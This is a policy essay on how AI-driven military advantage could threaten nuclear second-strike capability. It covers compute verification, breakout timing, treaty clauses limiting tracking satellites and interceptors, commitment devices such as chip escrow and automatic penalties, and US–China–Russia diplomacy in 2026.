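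None of these verification methods is ready yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centers but probably could after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. Verification devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to develop, while new chips would take years. Baker and colleagues think states could start whistleblower programs and interviews fairly soon, but warn that determined cheaters could get around the technical layers of verification until research advances substantially.

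Scale is a more basic obstacle. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and note that much smaller AI may be enough for narrow military tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². A chip that performs 500 trillion useful operations a second would reach the lower threshold in about 230 days, and eight such chips would reach it in about a month. Training a program to recognize missile trucks might take fewer than 10²² operations, in which case a state could do it without telling anyone.

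The draft would also let states keep using their existing AI models. That suits its purpose of preventing superintelligence, but a state could use those models to design radar satellites or interceptors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that it uses training thresholds as a proxy because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on it directly. Pimpale sees a similar mismatch in military AI, where governments can regulate the amount of computing more easily than they can verify a model's abilities, even though those abilities are what produce weapons.

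Finding undeclared chips would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply records, power monitoring, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, point to failures of existing export controls. They cite Singapore's 2025 fraud charges against three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. (Dodge and Hochberg say an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.) These cases involve companies evading American rules, and a treaty China had signed might work better. But a few hundred missing chips would be enough for a narrow military program.

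Compute accounting is therefore more useful for slowing the growth of a general AI lead than for proving that a state can't track submarines. It could still help verify a wider agreement, since a very large program to design satellites and interceptors might use enough computing to leave a visible gap in the accounts.

### How AI shortens breakout

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to achieve breakout, though no one has attempted the projects involved. He considers manufacturing the largest uncertainty, because much of the knowledge it needs is unwritten and therefore hard to teach to an AI system.

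A simple formula shows where AI would save the most time:

breakout time = R/a + B

R is the time that research and design would take without AI, a is the factor by which AI speeds them up, and B is the time needed to build, test and deploy the result. However large a becomes, breakout can't take less time than B, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The figures in the table are invented. For interceptors, R is 8 years and B is 3 years. For tracking software that runs on existing sensors, R is 3 years and B is about five weeks.

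| | No help from AI | Research 10 times faster | Research 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | 11 years | 3.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Tracking software | 3.1 years | 5 months | 7 weeks |

A limit protects the rival only if breakout takes longer than noticing the violation and responding to it. Suppose the rival would need six months to notice new interceptors and two years to add warheads and decoys. It could respond in time in every case in the top row, but not to the accelerated software, which it might never notice.

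This favors limits on hardware that is slow to build and easy to see. Such limits could be worth having even if there were still no way to check for submarine tracking. In the first section's invented example, an attacker with tracking but no missile defense still faced 37 warheads. Even with these limits, the rival would need mobile forces that were hard to find.

Faster factories could weaken even these limits. If AI halved the building time for interceptors and made research ten times faster, breakout would take 2.3 years, slightly less time than the rival needs. A state could also shorten breakout by keeping designs, parts and spare rockets ready. The ABM Treaty dealt with part of this problem by counting components in storage, and a new agreement would need a similar rule.

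### A clause for technology nobody has named

No treaty could list every sensor or weapon that AI might help to invent. Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty offers a model, provided that a new version also covers testing, the gap the Reagan administration tried to use. A modern clause might read:

1. Neither party shall test or deploy a system that can keep track of the other's missile submarines or mobile launchers, or intercept its long-range missiles, beyond the limits in this agreement. This applies whatever technology the system uses and whatever its owner says it is for.
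2. A party planning a new or modified system that might have such an ability shall give two years' notice, and shall not test or deploy it until both parties have agreed on specific limits.
3. The parties shall judge ability by features that the other party can observe, including the number of satellites, their orbits, their radar signals and the time between passes.
4. Each party shall count satellites that its companies own, and foreign satellites whose data it buys, toward its limits.

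Suppose an American company wants to launch 100 radar satellites to map floods and watch shipping. By the rough proportion used earlier for North Korea, where 20 satellites gave one pass every 29 minutes, 100 would give one about every 6 minutes. Suppose also that the parties have agreed on a minimum of 15 minutes between passes over areas where missile trucks patrol, long enough for a truck to drive 15 kilometers. That limit would allow only about 39 satellites, so the company would break the rule even if it had no military customers.

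The company could offer to switch off its radars over the patrol areas. The rival could check this with receivers on the ground, because an imaging radar has to send out pulses. But the rival would first have to say where its trucks patrolled, which would narrow the search for them, and the company could switch the radars back on within seconds. The company could also offer to deliver its images a day late. They would then be useless for following a truck but still good enough for many maps. However, nobody outside the company could confirm the delay.

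A cap on the number of satellites would give the rival much more warning, since the leading state would need a year or more to build and launch the satellites it lacked. However, the cap would also make maps slower to produce in emergencies. The fourth paragraph would stop the leading state from splitting the constellation among several companies, but secret purchases of foreign data would be hard to detect.

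The clause would be weakest against communications satellites used to detect radar echoes. They would send out no radar pulses of their own, so the rival could not identify them by the features in the third paragraph. The first paragraph would forbid this use, but the rival could not prove it was happening.

The second paragraph would also give each side a veto over the other's new satellites, and a suspicious government might use it to block ordinary commercial projects. The radar constellation that the United States plans to begin launching in 2028 would almost certainly exceed the limit, because continuous coverage is one of its goals. To accept the clause, Washington would have to shrink or abandon a system that its forces want for conventional war.

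## Arrangements that could hold a leader to its promise

A rival that catches the leading state breaking a promise may be unable to punish it. The test of any arrangement is therefore whether it would still restrain the leader after the leader had pulled ahead. Missiles that the rival could still fire would restrain the leader, and valuable property of the leader's held by a third country might. A treaty or a president's word would matter only while the leader cared about keeping it.

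### Leaving the rival able to retaliate

The leading state could tolerate its rival having a larger or more mobile nuclear arsenal. It would stop demanding cuts and stop treating new missile trucks and submarines as a provocation. A later government could reverse this policy, but the rival would still have the missiles it had built in the meantime.

How many warheads the rival needs depends on how well the leader could attack them. If the rival wants 20 to arrive on average, then

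warheads needed = 20 / (s × p)

where s is the share that would survive a first strike and p the share of survivors that would get past the leader's defenses.

| Survive the first strike | Get past the defenses | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 40 |
| 10% | 100% | 200 |
| 10% | 20% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 20% | 5,000 |

If all of China's roughly 600 warheads were ready to fire, about 60 would arrive in the second case, 12 in the third and two or three in the fourth. A bigger arsenal can make up for a moderate loss of survivability but not a collapse, especially if AI lets the leader build weapons faster than the rival can. Mobility may help more because it raises the share that survives.

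Some arms control rules make mobile missile launchers easier to find. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each country normally kept its mobile launchers in declared areas and had to open the garage roofs on request so that the other's satellites could count the launchers. American inspectors also counted missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, without learning where the army took them. A treaty meant to protect a second strike would do better to rely on factory counts.

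The United States has been asking China to stop its nuclear buildup. President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that "I'd love them not to do it", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He said the Chinese replied by asking whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Tolerating the buildup would not require Washington to give up any weapons, but it would expose Americans to more warheads if deterrence failed.

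A cap on interceptors would protect the missiles that survived. The cap has one advantage over most limits on AI-enabled weapons, which is that better software can't get around it completely. A kill vehicle can destroy only one warhead, so however accurate it becomes,

warheads that arrive ≥ warheads launched − kill vehicles

In the invented example from the first section, 73 of the rival's warheads survived, or 37 if the attacker could track submarines. If the attacker were limited to 20 kill vehicles, at least 53 warheads would get through in the first case and 17 in the second. With the ABM Treaty's original limit of 100 interceptors at a site, a perfect defense could stop them all. That limit was safe in 1972 because the Soviet Union could expect to have far more than 100 warheads left. A modern cap would have to be lower than the number of warheads the rival expected to survive an attack,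 but high enough to stop a few North Korean missiles. At four shots per warhead, 20 kill vehicles could engage five warheads.

The leader could abandon the cap after pulling ahead, but it would then need time to build more interceptors. The rival could add warheads during that time, but only if it still had the factories and money to do so.

### Sharing warnings and defenses

The leading state could also give its rival data on missile launches. This would reduce the danger of a false alarm, which matters most to a rival that relies on launch on warning. Around New Year 2000, when the Russian and American governments worried that computer faults might disrupt their warning systems, officers from both countries watched American launch data together in Colorado. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent center in Moscow. Disputes over taxes and legal liability held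 it up, and it never opened.

Sharing warning data would not restrain a leader that had decided to attack, because the leader could immediately cut off or falsify the feed. The rival would be safer if the leader helped it build its own warning satellites, provided the rival could inspect them for hidden switches that would disable them.

Reagan made the most ambitious offer of this kind in a July 1986 letter to Gorbachev. He proposed that both countries limit their missile defense work to research and testing for five years. A country that then wanted to deploy defenses would have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles. If two years of talks failed, it could deploy them after giving six months' notice.

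At Reykjavik that October, Reagan repeated that the United States would share its defenses. He compared them to the gas masks countries kept after banning poison gas. Both sides would have given up their ballistic missiles, he said, and would need protection only against cheats or a madman. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union. Sharing SDI, he said, would be a second American revolution. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought its benefits would not be shared. The talks broke down over SDI, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts.

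Reagan may well have meant his promise to share the defenses, but his second term would end in January 1989, long before anyone could deploy them. His successors would have had to hand over some of the country's most advanced sensors and computers to its main enemy. Gorbachev's examples were good evidence of how the American government treated much less sensitive technology. Under the July letter, the United States could also have deployed a shield without sharing it once the talks had failed.

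Even an honest exchange might have left the Soviet Union less secure if the ballistic missiles had remained. Suppose that, without shields, a first strike would leave its victim with 150 of 1,000 warheads. If each country has a shield that can stop 200, the victim's retaliation fails unless its own shield saves more than 50 extra warheads. The attacker can overwhelm that shield by concentrating warheads on chosen targets, while the victim has to retaliate with whatever is left. Reagan's plan would have avoided this problem by abolishing the missiles, which was much harder than building a shield together.

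An AI leader that offered to share its missile defenses would face similar doubts. It could share today's interceptors while continuing to improve its own, and its engineers would know the weaknesses of the system they had given away.

### Property in another country's hands

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative devices for restraining a state that already has overwhelming power. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and offer them for a future in which preventive war looks like a serious danger.

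One arrangement is *escrow*, in which the leading state would hand money, assets or computing power to an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This would be a concrete version of the deposit discussed in the section on commitment.

Escrow has worked for exchanges that take a few hours. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England. The bank could release the money once Algeria certified that the American hostages had left Iran. A promise never to attack has no final step that could trigger the release of a deposit, and a leader that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can attack afterward.

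In Patell and Guest's best proposal, the leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet for as long as it kept its promise. If the leader attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Governments already use remote access to chips as leverage. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

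The leader could instead get its deposit back a set number of years after its AI reached an agreed level of ability. That would give the rival time to catch up or negotiate, which may be enough.

The deposit has to remain valuable as the leader grows richer. If the leader kept 30% of its chips abroad and then doubled the number at home every year, the chips abroad would make up only about 5% of the total after three years. The leader would have to keep adding to the deposit, and it could stop. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

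A very powerful leader might also take the deposited chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so that the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But a host strong enough to resist the leader would be hard to find, and a host that leaned toward the rival might seize the chips without cause.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine suggests that even a large deposit may not be enough. Russia kept roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in Western countries, which froze the money after the invasion. The reserves were not a formal escrow, though, and Moscow may not have expected to lose them. An agreement that spelled out the penalty would at least remove that uncertainty.

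### Weapons that fire only in response

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields* in 1987, weapons with built-in limits that prevent an owner from using them to attack first. In Patell and Guest's version, sensors gather evidence of an attack, a computer checks it against agreed conditions, and the weapon stays locked until those conditions are met. If most of a leader's arsenal worked this way, the leader could defend itself but not launch a disarming strike.

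American nuclear weapons have locks, called permissive action links, that require a code. They show that a state can build a dependable lock into a weapon. But they stop a rogue officer or a thief, not the government, which holds the codes. Locks on an active shield would have to restrain the government itself, so the rival would need to inspect them, make sure nobody had tampered with them, and check that the leader was not building replacements without locks.

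Both sides would also have a reason to manipulate what the shield's sensors detect. The leader could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while the rival could jam the sensors during a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating the conditions for unlocking the weapons, each side might push for the ones it secretly knew how to fake.

Missile defense is a particularly awkward case. An interceptor already fires only at a missile that someone else has launched, yet it helps with a disarming strike by stopping the retaliation. To prevent this, the computer would have to determine who started the war and leave the leader's cities undefended if the leader did. A government might accept a cap on interceptors, but building a defense designed to let nuclear warheads through would be extraordinary.

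Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction such as *geofencing*, which disables a weapon outside or inside a certain area, might be easier to agree on. The device only has to detect its own location. They give the example of a Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. Such a missile could not be used in a first strike against that adversary, but it could not be used to retaliate either, so the United States could not apply the idea to its whole nuclear force.

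Geofencing makes more sense for drones that hunt submarines. The leader could program them to shut down inside a rival's bastion, which would create something like the submarine sanctuaries that negotiators once discussed. However, satellite navigation doesn't work underwater, so the drones would have to estimate their position by other means. The rival would also need assurance that the leader had not built a second fleet without the restriction.

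### Automatic penalties

*Automatic degradation* would punish a first strike rather than prevent it. The leader would connect sensors to assets it valued, such as its AI systems, weapons or financial networks. If the sensors detected that the leader had attacked first, the mechanism would lock or destroy those assets without any human decision. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centers.

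The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Because a veto would end the relief, Iran's supporters on the Council could not use one to protect it. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. The penalty was automatic on paper, but other governments still had to enforce it, and it applied to a state much weaker than the Council's permanent members.

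A device wired to a data center would not need anyone's cooperation, but it would need a reliable trigger. Satellites and seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion quickly, but they can't establish on their own whether the leader or another country caused it, or whether the leader was striking first or retaliating. A disarming strike with cyberattacks and small conventional weapons would be even harder to identify.

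The rival might fake the evidence to make the leader destroy its own assets. Accidental false alarms would also be dangerous. If the device had a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 years would be about 18%. An override would prevent such accidents, but a leader that had decided to attack could use it too. A temporary lock would do less damage in a false alarm but would be a weaker deterrent.

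The leader could also build new AI systems that the device didn't cover. Patell and Guest consider making the trigger respond to this too, so that secretly training an uncovered system would shut down the existing ones. But the rival would then have to find the secret program, which raises the verification problems described in the previous section.

A cruder, nonautomatic version of this penalty may already exist. American agencies have reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, broke into the networks of American infrastructure. If China could shut off power to American data centers after an attack, that penalty would be more believable than one the United States operated, because China would control it. But this would last only until better American AI found and removed the intruders.

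### Surviving without the leader's cooperation

Two RAND proposals from 2026 rely less on promises. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would use new capabilities with visible restraint. Each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress, to make panic less likely. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure and prepare society to keep functioning through attacks and accidents.

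Mazarr models this resilience on guaranteed retaliation. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, and he wants the same to be true of an attack that uses superintelligence. A rival that could survive such an attack and hit back would restrain the leader regardless of what the leader had promised.

Because Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually, his proposal fits two states whose AI capabilities stay fairly close. He wants the United States to avoid falling far behind but doesn't propose that it protect China from doing so. If China fell far behind, its safety would depend on its own resilience and on American restraint in using the lead. None of his four elements limits submarine tracking or interceptors. Better intelligence could make a rival's deterrent more vulnerable, because some of the satellites that watch its AI projects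 might also help find its missile trucks.

Frelinger and Mueller start from the possibility that a rival gets ahead. Under their "Rideout" strategy, the United States would prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, make its AI industry harder to disrupt, and try to leave its leaders with as many options as possible afterward. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

They wrote it as advice for the United States, but the reasoning suits a weaker nuclear power even better. China could invest in decoys, covered roads, seabed sensors around its bastions and warning satellites, all without American consent. This approach meets the test well because it requires no promise from the leader. But the trailing state must prepare against weapons it may not be able to imagine, with poorer AI and perhaps less time. The leader could make this easier by not interfering, for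 example by letting the rival buy the ordinary industrial equipment it needs to build tunnels or electric missile trucks. Gorbachev's complaint about machine tools suggests that such sales are unlikely.

### Treaties, pledges and policies

The leading state could make the same promise in a treaty, in a pledge that its rival matches, or in a unilateral policy. The table compares how each kind of arrangement has ended or might end.

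| Form | How the leader can leave | What leaving costs | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Formal notice, often six months | The rival is free of its limits too, and Congress may object | ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002 |
| Reciprocal pledge | An announcement, or quietly stopping | The rival may stop as well | Cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, from 1991 |
| Unilateral policy | A new order from the president | Usually little | Assurance on warhead accuracy, 1969 to 1974 |

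The reciprocal pledges of 1991 were made quickly and have partly held. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range land-based nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side allowed inspections, but both withdrew thousands of weapons. The United States later accused Russia of keeping some it had promised to eliminate, and has since begun developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

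A treaty usually lasts longer than a unilateral promise because leaving it is public and affects both sides, but the end of the ABM Treaty suggests that this matters less when the rival is weak. A treaty does more good if it produces conditions that remain after it ends, such as a rival force spread over many submarines or an interceptor industry too small to expand quickly.

A unilateral policy may be the easiest to adopt, since it needs neither the rival's agreement nor a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening such a policy through domestic law. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state. A disarming strike could be over before either deadline in the current War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and generally to end them within 60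 days unless Congress approves.

Congress could also learn earlier about the weapons themselves. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, and it may tell only a handful of committee leaders and staff about some of these. Patell and Guest propose ending that exception for weapons that AI helped create. More members of Congress would then know if the navy had found a way to track Chinese submarines, and could refuse to fund it. A president can't repeal such a law alone. But lawmakers may be no more willing than the president to give up an advantage once the country has it, and China would not have access to the secret briefings.

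The same paper suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. That would signal intent, but a later government could order a new version.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and Russia have had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration then promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control but by September had not engaged constructively with Russia or China. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such talks.

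In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

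Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin then met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They announced talks on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association reports that their joint statement included no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks, and Mint adds that they gave no timetable. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers.

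China has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will accept limits of its own. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published statement, a possible sign that China's position is softening. But the omission doesn't commit him to anything, and Washington and Beijing had not held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control since November 2023.

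Politics at home may limit what the leaders can deliver. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington to test the truce. None of the announcements so far would stop either country from developing a way to disarm the other.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made more progress on keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries promised to maintain human control over all actions involved in using nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that China attended but did not sign, and that the organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use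 nuclear weapons.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported Xi's position more loosely, as a call to keep AI under human control. Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it.

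Even with clear definitions and strict enforcement, these pledges would not protect a country's second-strike capability, because they only govern who decides to attack. A president could keep the pledge while using AI to track every Chinese submarine, design the interceptors and plan the attack, as long as a person gave the order. The incident channel would not reveal such a plan either, since a submarine-tracking system that worked as intended would not count as an accident.

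In some cases, a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches could even leave the weaker state less protected. A government that fears an attack on its leadership might want a dead hand that retaliates automatically, and the pledge would rule that out. The pledge is still worth making, because a machine that launched by mistake could kill millions of people, but it would take away little that the leader needs for a disarming strike.

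Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to recognize a false alarm. A country can wait to retaliate if it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack. China would find it much harder to agree to wait if it thought American satellites and submarines could find its missiles before launch, so limits on those capabilities may have to come first.
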